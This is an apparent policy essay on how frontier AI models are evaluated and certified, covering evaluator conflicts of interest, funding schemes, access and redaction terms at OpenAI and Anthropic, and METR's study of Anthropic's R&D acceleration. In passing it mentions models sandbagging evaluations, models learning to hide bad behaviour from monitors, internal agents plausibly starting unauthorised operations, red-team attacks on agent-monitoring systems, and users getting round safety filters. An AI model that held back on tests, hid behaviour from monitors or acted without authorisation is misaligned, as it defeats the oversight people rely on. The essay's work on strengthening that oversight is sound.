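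Certificates can also depend on one another. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how certain Infineon chips generated encryption keys, which let attackers recover the private key. Infineon's chips were certified at high assurance levels, and makers of identity cards had built certified products on them. In June 2017 a memo to EU governments named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia did not learn that its national identity cards were vulnerable until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use them to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues later traced the references between certificates and found that more than a hundred certificates led back to the chips in the two named products. The certificate for Estonia's cards did not, because they used a different chip with the same faulty software library.

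A certifier can act on a newly discovered flaw if it hears about it. After the disclosure of EUCLEAK, a flaw that allowed attackers to copy security keys, Germany's information security office had to recertify some products. They met the criteria only with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

Even before anything changes, the certifier may be unable to check what the laboratory sends it. Suppose an evaluator tries a wrong password on the router over an encrypted connection. The recording will show an encrypted exchange and then a closed connection, but not why the router closed it, so the reviewer has to trust the evaluator's notes. Some tests also need a modified version of the product, for instance to make a component fail on demand, so the evidence comes from a slightly different product from the one customers will buy.

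AI evaluators face a similar difficulty. When a model fails to complete an attack, they may not be able to tell from the record whether it was incapable, was holding back, or would have succeeded with a better prompt.

### Certifying a company's procedures

AI companies can already obtain certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, but these cover the management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. The standard requires the organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors need to know, to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

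Neither standard sets a pass mark for a model. Suppose Brackwater's procedures require an uplift study before every release and the chief executive's signature on any remaining risk. Its staff measure an uplift of 18 points, which is 13 above Brackwater's own limit, and file the report. The chief executive signs a waiver. An auditor who samples the files will find that everyone followed the procedure, so the certificate can remain valid.

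The auditor has made no mistake, because certifying a system is different from certifying a product. ISO lists the two separately among the things a body can assess, and a draft guide to certification schemes, ISO (2025), covers them in separate annexes. A customer who sees an ISO certificate on an AI company's website may not notice which of the two it covers.

Good procedures make test results more credible. A reviewer has more reason to trust Brackwater's figures if an auditor has confirmed that the company reliably records which version it tested. Common Criteria also relies partly on procedures. According to Janovsky and colleagues, its main assumption is that a correct development process will most likely produce a secure product.

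ISO/IEC 17065 allows a certification scheme to combine product tests with regular checks of the client's management system. NTIA thinks that responsibility for proving claims about an AI system should last for the system's whole life. A combined scheme might suit AI models that change every few weeks, because full uplift studies are too slow to repeat for every update. A certifier could test one version thoroughly, then audit how the company decides which updates need new tests. The certificate for the 5-point limit would still apply only to tested versions, because an audit of procedures can't measure how much an update helps a novice.

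## Conflict-of-interest rules for AI evaluators and auditors

Product certifiers work under detailed rules about who may pay them, advise them or sit on their committees. Those rules don't apply to most AI evaluators, because the groups that test Anthropic's or OpenAI's models publish reports and do not issue certificates. Some of these groups have written their own rules.

An outside evaluator makes the same kinds of small choices that let a developer skew its own results. In Brackwater's uplift study, the evaluator has to decide how much computer experience disqualifies a "novice", and whether a result of 7 points with a wide margin of error counts as "over the limit" or "inconclusive". A tie to Brackwater could lead the evaluator to make both decisions in the company's favor.

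The fullest proposal for dealing with such ties is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues that outside auditors should check AI companies' safety claims using non-public information. Several of its 48 authors work for groups that would do this auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in how strict the rules are. A shorter set of rules, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight evaluation and research groups founded in December 2025. The Forum's founders include METR and AVERI, Brundage's organisation.

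### Fees, bonuses and consulting

An evaluator's hope of being hired again can be worth a lot of money. Suppose Brackwater pays an evaluator $1 million a year, which is roughly where Brundage and colleagues put the lowest price of a moderately thorough audit. The evaluator thinks Brackwater will renew the contract with 90% probability after a favourable finding and 40% after an unfavourable one. The favourable finding is then worth this much in next year's expected fees:

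(0.9 − 0.4) × $1 million = $500,000

A fee that depends on the result, such as an extra $200,000 if the claim holds, makes the same incentive explicit. Brundage and colleagues would ban such fees, and Apollo Research and SecureBio, an evaluator of biological risks, both refuse them. The ban removes the $200,000 but not the $500,000, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable finding.

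A revenue cap limits how much of an evaluator's income may come from one client. The evaluator can then afford to lose any one contract, even though the contract is still just as valuable. In other industries the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If all clients pay the same amount, a 10% cap requires at least ten clients and a 15% cap at least seven. Few companies build the most advanced models, and an evaluator that worked only for six of them, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each and break both caps. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, though they don't propose a number. They add that an evaluator could stay under a cap more easily by also working for AI companies that build less advanced models or by doing other kinds of work.

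An evaluator that also consults for the same client earns a second fee and has a reason to defend its own advice. If an evaluator helped Brackwater design the filter that blocks hacking requests, finding that novices can easily get round the filter would count against the evaluator's own work. Brundage and colleagues ask for strict boundaries between audits and consulting, a weaker rule than the complete ban that product certifiers face.

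### Shares, jobs and friendships

Owning shares can give an evaluator a financial stake in the result. If the lead evaluator owns $400,000 of shares in Brackwater, the company she is evaluating, and a bad finding would cut their value by 10%, reporting it would cost her $40,000. Shares in a competitor would tempt her toward a bad finding.

Brundage and colleagues state that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but a footnote relaxes this considerably. The lead auditor may hold no direct equity and must disclose indirect conflicts, while everyone else need only disclose what they own. The footnote allows this because many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell at short notice. Indirect holdings are harder to rule out, since anyone with an index fund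 may own a small part of a large AI company.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) is stricter about junior staff. Apollo recuses anyone considered to have a financial interest in an organisation from taking any part in its evaluation. Recusal works well when other people can do the job, but in a team of 15 to 20, the size Brundage and colleagues give for Apollo, the recused person may be the only one who knows the subject.

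Past employment can bias a finding even when no money is involved. Someone who built Brackwater's monitoring system, or worked beside the people who did, may trust it more than an outsider would. Expected employment can also bias a finding, since an evaluator who hopes to join Brackwater next year has a reason not to annoy its managers. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period, which would require people to wait before moving between developer and evaluator in either direction, but do not say how long it should last.

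The length of the cooling-off period matters more in AI than in most industries because models change so quickly. Product certifiers often use two years. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and two years earlier it was testing OpenAI's o1-preview, now several generations old. Someone who left a developer in 2024 would have lost most old loyalties by 2026, but also much of the useful knowledge.

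A long relationship between an evaluator and a client can have a similar effect to past employment. Rotation addresses this by replacing the lead evaluator, or the whole firm, after a set number of years. For their more demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues instead want engagements lasting several years so that auditors can monitor a company continuously. To compensate, they would have several auditors at once and an oversight body that could inspect the audit itself.

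Friendships and romantic relationships are the hardest ties to regulate. An evaluator may soften a sentence about a team because her partner is on it, and no revenue figure or employment record will reveal this. Evaluators with close ties should recuse themselves. For ordinary friendships, disclosure is probably the most anyone can ask in a field this small, though a reader told that an evaluator has friends at Brackwater still has to guess how much those friendships affected the report.

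### What the published rules require

The rules differ most on whether the company may pay.

| Tie | Brundage and colleagues | SecureBio, applying AEF-1 | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the assessed company | Allowed for less demanding audits, without material dependence on one client | Sometimes accepts funding for costs, and discloses whether it did | Refused | Fair market value, generally requested |
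| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | Banned | Does not arise | Banned |
| Other money from the company | Strict boundary between audits and consulting | No financial or organisational control by developers | Accepts free use of models, for research as well as evaluations | No grants or investments outside the contract |
| Shares | None held directly by the lead auditor; disclosure by others | Disclosure of relevant conflicts | Conflicts reduced where possible, the rest disclosed | Recusal |
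| Past or expected jobs | Cooling-off period in both directions | Disclosure of relevant conflicts | Conflicts reduced where possible, the rest disclosed | No specific rule in its published norms |

AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. An evaluator that earned half its income from Brackwater could therefore comply by disclosing that fact. SecureBio adds that no developer may exercise "organizational or financial control" over its work, but an evaluator can depend on a developer financially without being controlled by it. A client that supplies 40% of an evaluator's income may influence what it writes even though the client has no right to give it orders.

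Other phrases leave the evaluator to judge its own conflicts. METR is committed to mitigating them "where possible", and presumably decides for itself what is possible. Apollo's recusal rule applies to a person "considered to have" a financial interest, but doesn't specify who decides this. A fixed revenue cap is cruder, but an outsider with access to the accounts could check it.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits in four levels of assurance, according to how much confidence they justify, and set stricter conflict-of-interest rules at higher levels. At the first level, where an auditor relies heavily on what the company says, they ask for standard disclosures and little else. The second adds cooling-off periods, a range of clients and published terms of engagement. From the third level up, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. They consider the third and fourth levels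 infeasible for now, so in practice their proposal still lets Brackwater pay its auditor.

### METR's independence from fees but not from access

An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can still face conflicts of interest through its donors. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has not accepted funding from AI companies and, according to its *Featured Research* page, takes no compensation for risk assessments. It is funded by donations and a small contract to give technical help to the EU's AI Office. It also can't accept donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction, but its statement of this rule does not mention former employees or investors.

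METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. No developer could threaten it by withholding a $1 million fee, so a revenue cap would have no financial leverage to limit.

Developers give METR access to their models, some of them unreleased, and large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model. METR uses the tokens for its evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Testing the donor's model with them is part of the evaluation, but tokens spent on other research are closer to a grant in kind, which Apollo's rule against side grants might forbid. METR takes no fee for its work, unlike Apollo, but it accepts extra support that Apollo refuses. A company could therefore try to influence either organization by withdrawing what it provides.

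METR could fairly easily address the problem with the tokens by buying those it uses for general research, or by publishing what they would have cost so that readers could count them as income. Access has no such remedy, because an evaluator needs it to test an unreleased model and can't buy it if the developer refuses. METR lists 22 risk assessments on its home page, 19 of which involved a company's cooperation. The other three were of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download.

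METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about how this dependence affected METR's work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

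Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is good editing, but METR would probably have been less careful about leaving out a flattering one, and readers can't see how many borderline cases there were. The decision about comparisons has a clearer drawback, because a hospital or government department choosing between two developers would want to know which one watches its agents more closely.

METR stands by its conclusions, including the uncomfortable one that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations, although they couldn't have made them very robust. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and another three attacking OpenAI's, and reported new vulnerabilities in both. This is decent evidence that depending on companies for access doesn't stop METR from finding faults,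 but it is weaker evidence about the findings that would hurt a company most. A company that invites someone to attack its monitoring wants to know about the vulnerabilities, but it has much less reason to welcome a conclusion that it should not release a model or that its competitor is safer.

A commenter on the summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* argues that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation. This seems right as long as testing is voluntary, but it would be less true if the law required an evaluation or if customers would not buy a model without one. Brundage and colleagues write that mandatory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight partly relieve the same pressure on auditors in fields outside AI.

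Apart from access, METR is also tied to developers through its advice on their safety policies, which set out when a company will add safeguards. Many developers have adopted policies built on an approach that METR prototyped, and METR now reviews the risk reports of some of the same companies. If that approach proved inadequate, it would be awkward for METR to say so. In 2023, however, developers had few others they could have asked for advice.

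Donations can also create a conflict of interest, in the opposite direction from fees. People who give money to prevent AI catastrophes may be less willing to fund a group that keeps finding no danger. METR's many donors make it less dependent on any one of them, but that doesn't remove the conflict if most of them worry about AI catastrophes. Someone who distrusts METR for being too close to the companies should probably be a little suspicious of its reasons for alarm too.

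### Who else could choose and pay the assessor

Choosing an evaluator and paying it are separate powers, and a reform that transfers only one may achieve little. Suppose a common fund pays every evaluator but Brackwater still chooses its own. A lenient evaluator will still get more work, so the $500,000 incentive remains.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund paid for by the leading AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body those companies support, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. The case for a pool is that no company pays its own assessor directly, and assessors' income is steadier than under philanthropy. Six audits a year at $1 million each would cost $6 million, which companies of this size could easily share. Brundage and colleagues also think a small levy could pay for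 a substantial expansion of auditing.

Companies could still influence evaluators who are paid from a shared fund. If contributions are voluntary, companies can stop paying, and if an industry body runs the fund, its members share an interest in evaluators who don't cause trouble for the industry. A compulsory levy run by an outside body would avoid both problems but would need a law. The fund's managers would still have to decide who gets the money, and small evaluators might come to depend on them as much as they now depend on companies.

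A regulator could collect the money and choose the assessor. Its staff would have no reason to want Brackwater's model to pass, and an assessor who disappointed Brackwater could still expect more work. But a government that wants a national AI company to succeed may prefer a lenient assessor, and one that has promised to be tough may prefer a harsh one. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone will have the necessary technical expertise and speed. They report that Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so a government can build such expertise if it pays for it. The US equivalent has substantially less.

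Under random assignment, no one chooses the assessor; an administrator draws one by lot from a list of qualified assessors. If next year's draw does not depend on this year's finding, a favourable finding brings the assessor no extra work from Brackwater, and the $500,000 incentive falls to zero. Brackwater also cannot shop for a lenient assessor. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, combined random assignment with payment from a common pool.

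A lottery needs a long enough list of assessors. If only three groups can run a serious study of hacking and two have ties to Brackwater, only one is eligible. A random draw may also assign a group that specialises in deceptive behaviour to test for biological weapons, unless the administrator keeps a separate list for each subject, which would make each list shorter. Companies would also have to show their secrets to more people. The administrator can still reward or punish assessors by adding or removing names, and so needs to be independent too.

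Insurers are, in theory, the most appealing choice to pay auditors. An insurer that has to pay when a model causes harm loses money if it underestimates the risk and loses customers if it overestimates it. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention for this reason. Two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, although their paper recommends no single payment model.

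An insurer cares only about the losses it will have to pay. If Brackwater's policy pays up to $500 million and its model helps cause $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. It would therefore have much more reason to study the common accidents that lead to many ordinary claims than the rare disasters that safety evaluators worry about most. Insurers also have little history from which to price such disasters. An insurer that excludes AI risks from its policies has no reason to pay anyone to measure them, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about such exclusions.

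Large customers could pay instead, such as a group of hospitals that wants to use Brackwater's model. They would want an accurate answer about the uses they care about. But each would prefer that the others paid, and none would have much reason to investigate harm to people outside the group.

Philanthropy already pays for a good deal of this work. It breaks the financial link between evaluator and company, but Tech Policy Press calls it unpredictable and too small to support a system that can grow. METR has raised $71 million, but a new evaluator without its reputation may find fundraising much harder, and a lottery or a revenue cap would need new evaluators.

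Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well any of these alternatives work, and call for research and for progress towards them by the end of 2026. A compulsory levy combined with random assignment looks like the strongest pairing in theory, because the company would neither pay its assessor directly nor choose it. This pairing is also among the hardest to start, because it needs a law and more assessors than now exist.

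### When strict rules leave too few people

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. They put METR's staff at between 21 and 50. Any conflict-of-interest rule that excludes people makes this small group smaller.

Suppose 40 people in the world could lead or staff a good study of whether Brackwater's model helps novices to hack. Ten worked at Brackwater in the past two years, another twelve own its shares, and eight more have advised it. If the rules exclude all thirty, the ten who remain can form only one team for a study that needs six people. Brackwater will know who they are, and they will know that nobody can replace them. The strict rule removes the conflicts of interest but gives these ten people a monopoly on the work. If they are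 also less skilled than the people excluded, they may miss dangers that a slightly biased expert would have caught.

The shortage also makes cooling-off periods expensive. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR needs staff who follow the latest safety research, so it has to compete for them directly with AI companies. A researcher who would have to wait two years before taking a job at a developer may ask METR for higher pay, or go straight to the developer. METR refuses company money, which makes higher pay harder to fund, although its recent fundraising must help.

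Brundage and colleagues would let people with recent ties to a company take a limited part in auditing it. Someone who has just left Brackwater could be a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, such as explaining how its logs work, while someone without such ties leads the audit and answers for its conclusions. Any exception to the normal rules would need a reason and a prominent disclosure. They recognise that the lead auditor could lead in name only while the subcontractor does the real work. To reduce this risk, they suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which they say has improved results in financial auditing.

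The lead auditor's signature helps only if she understands the work. Otherwise, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, she may simply approve what the expert proposes. She could protect herself by giving the former employee tasks whose results somebody else can check. It is reasonable for the former employee to explain how Brackwater stores its test records, but not to decide whether 7 points counts as "over the limit".

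## Who controls access to the model and publication of the findings

An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a developer still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, read internal records and publish their contents. The developer can shape the evaluator's evidence by granting some of these permissions and withholding others.

### How a company can shape an honest report

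Suppose Brackwater invites an honest, competent group to check its claim about novices and hacking. Its choice of group can still make a favourable result more likely, because a group that specialises in biological weapons may overlook weaknesses that a hacking specialist would find.

Brackwater also chooses which version of the model the evaluators get. The uplift might be 3 points with the model's filter on and 18 with it off. A report on the filtered version alone would be accurate, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who gets round the filter. Brackwater sets the time limit as well. Evaluators who get six days won't have time for an uplift study and will have to use automated tests instead.

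The choice of staff for interviews can have a large effect. Suppose 3 of Brackwater's 30 engineers know that the filter often fails in long conversations. If the evaluators pick five engineers at random, the chance that they speak to at least one of the three is:

1 − C(27,5) / C(30,5) ≈ 0.43

Here C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five people from n. If Brackwater picks the five, it can reduce the chance to zero.

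Brackwater can then redact the report. Suppose the evaluators have ten pieces of evidence, four favourable to the company and six unfavourable. If Brackwater removes six for reasons unrelated to what they show, the remaining four will, on average, have the same mix as the original ten. If it removes the six unfavourable ones and calls them confidential, readers will see only favourable evidence. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the evaluators are allowed to explain how the redactions changed the balance of evidence.

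Brackwater can also delay publication until after the launch. By then customers will have bought the model, and criticism of the findings will come too late to affect the decision to release it.

### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says in a footnote that both sides informally understood this review as a check for confidential information. The review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

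OpenAI had little reason to test that informal understanding, because METR's main conclusions were reassuring. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have honored it if METR had found the model too dangerous to release.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in their negotiations as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

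Ten days later, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. According to CNA, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing what was redacted. This is a clear improvement on METR's June arrangement with OpenAI, in which METR relied on an informal understanding.

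OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, while Goodfire will analyse models during training. Under all the arrangements in the table, the developer still decides whether to release the model, and the evaluator cannot block the release.

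| Arrangement | Access | Selection | Publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's written answers | OpenAI chose the evaluator | OpenAI had to approve the report | OpenAI could block anything based on non-public information |
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations, such as one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic chooses the evaluator | Anthropic must approve | Part of the approval |
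| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than in the lowest tier | Anthropic chooses the evaluator | No approval needed | Allowed, but the evaluator may challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Six METR staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the systems access of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic chooses the evaluator | No approval needed | Narrowly defined; METR may challenge them publicly |
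| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI picks the staff whom Apollo may interview | Two reports, with a special rule for staff conversations | Confidential material, including evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Saved versions, test records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI and METR agree the scope; METR sets priorities within it | Reports to follow | OpenAI normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions |
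| OpenAI and Transluce | Models and safety documents that OpenAI approves in advance | OpenAI approves the researchers whom Transluce may consult | Reports to follow | OpenAI's normal practice |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI chose the evaluator | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | OpenAI's normal practice |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives rewards for success. Access to records from this training matters because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitors. METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that evaluators couldn't rule this out with traditional pre-release tests and would need deep access to internal systems. OpenAI's November agreement gives METR some of that access.

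OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, cited by Mother Jones, that the evaluators' work will be "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. METR's proposal called for evaluators to have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team, and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much control. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

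OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the November terms do not meet this pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may widen access later. For now, METR could miss a problem that appeared only in one of OpenAI's other training runs.

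Anthropic's terms for its lowest tier are hardly better than OpenAI's terms for METR in June. Anthropic told Reuters that it needs approval rights while new evaluators learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. Inexperienced evaluators do make mistakes, but Anthropic could point them out in comments or publish a reply. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

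### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose Brackwater had the same rule, and an engineer told the evaluators that the company's monitoring of its AI agents was off for two weeks in July. The evaluators could ask Brackwater to confirm this or look for a gap in the monitoring logs. If they found a gap, they could establish the finding without Brackwater's confirmation. If they couldn't see the logs and Brackwater refused to confirm the engineer's account, they could publish the refusal but not the account.

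The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. A formal attestation also puts the company on record, which makes it stronger evidence than an anonymous remark. The rule works best for events that appear in records the evaluator can read, and badly for events that people may remember but never wrote down, such as a manager telling a team not to investigate a problem. In Apollo's case, OpenAI also chooses which people Apollo can ask.

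Employees also have to feel safe speaking to evaluators. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

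Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said the dismissals showed remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

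OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a statement on X in which OpenAI said that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it agreed with the recommendations in their letter. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, quotes a fuller statement in which OpenAI said that its investigation had confirmed mishandling "outside established company procedures". OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. Mowshowitz observes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but that is weak evidence because they know so little about what happened.

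Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to help METR may share a document he thinks is necessary for that work, even though OpenAI considers it secret. If the limits were unclear, he could sincerely believe he was doing his job while OpenAI sincerely saw a breach. But OpenAI says its policies are clear, and the researchers say its reasons are a pretext.

Whoever is right, OpenAI's employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving contact with evaluators. An employee who doesn't know what was allowed may share very little. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help, as would private interviews, which METR proposed in October. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, though its scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

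### METR's reviews and study of Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models for about a year when Anthropic announced the three tiers. For a pilot in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The reviews were not always favourable. METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, given its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

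That review shows that Anthropic let METR publish serious criticism. However, METR acknowledges in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not check whether Anthropic was right to keep some of the underlying evidence private.

The most informative case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI in its own research. A company whose models help build their successors might lose the ability to understand or control them in time.

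METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this work began before the company's commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it.

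METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually grade. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies partly on a score that combines results from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

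METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, but called this estimate very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

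METR measured a higher speedup than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier in its report on the model Haiku 5.5, because METR's access let it include newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. An evaluator with access only to those models could have reported honestly and still missed much of the acceleration.

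Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they can't check how METR interpreted it.

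Hiding this evidence is a serious loss, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. This may be the most alarming conclusion in the study, yet METR had little confidence in it and had changed its mind several times. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Outside experts on computing power or training data might have found a bottleneck that METR missed.

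METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

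The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but "about 2" would have conveyed that estimate better. Scripps News quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Without access to the private version, METR couldn't have known how unsure Anthropic was.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The public learned this in November. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models, according to dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The delay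 was largely due to the length of METR's study, which ended only a week before publication.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said revealing exactly what drove the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions, many of which matched his own. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis.

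The study tests METR's freedom less than it may appear to. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and some investors would welcome the finding that its models were improving twice as fast. Anthropic did let METR publish the less convenient finding that the company had understated its acceleration. It is still unclear what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should not release a profitable model.

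### Weighing secrecy against scrutiny

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator who learns a training method at one company will still know it when working with the other. METR itself thinks developers should be able to check reports for trade secrets. The dispute is about how much developers may remove, who judges whether a removal is justified, and how much to tell readers about it.

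Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. The first measure would discourage staff from speaking frankly. The second would strain a small field. If Apollo has 15 to 20 people, the six at OpenAI are 30% to 40% of Apollo's staff.

Preventing misuse is the best reason for withholding some evidence. If SecureBio found a way to get instructions for a biological weapon from a model, it would be foolish to publish the method. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for not sharing everything. Preventing misuse justifies removing the dangerous details, but not giving Anthropic a right to approve the whole report. SecureBio could still disclose that it had found a serious weakness and whether Anthropic had fixed it.

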